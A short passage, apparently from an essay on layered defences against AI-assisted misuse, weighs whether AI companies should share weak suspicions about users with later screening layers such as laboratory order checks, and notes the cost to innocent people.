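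Defenders can also make layers fail together less often by sharing information. Suppose an AI company has weak suspicions about 40 of the 100 misusers who got past it in the earlier example, and a warning halves the next layer's miss rate for those 40. About 54 people would then get past both layers instead of 68. But most weak suspicions are about innocent people, whose laboratory orders might be delayed because of something they once asked a chatbot. Such warnings would be justified only if the recipient responded by asking questions rather than refusing the order, and they would be easiest to justify for the few subjects where a missed case could kill thousands of people.
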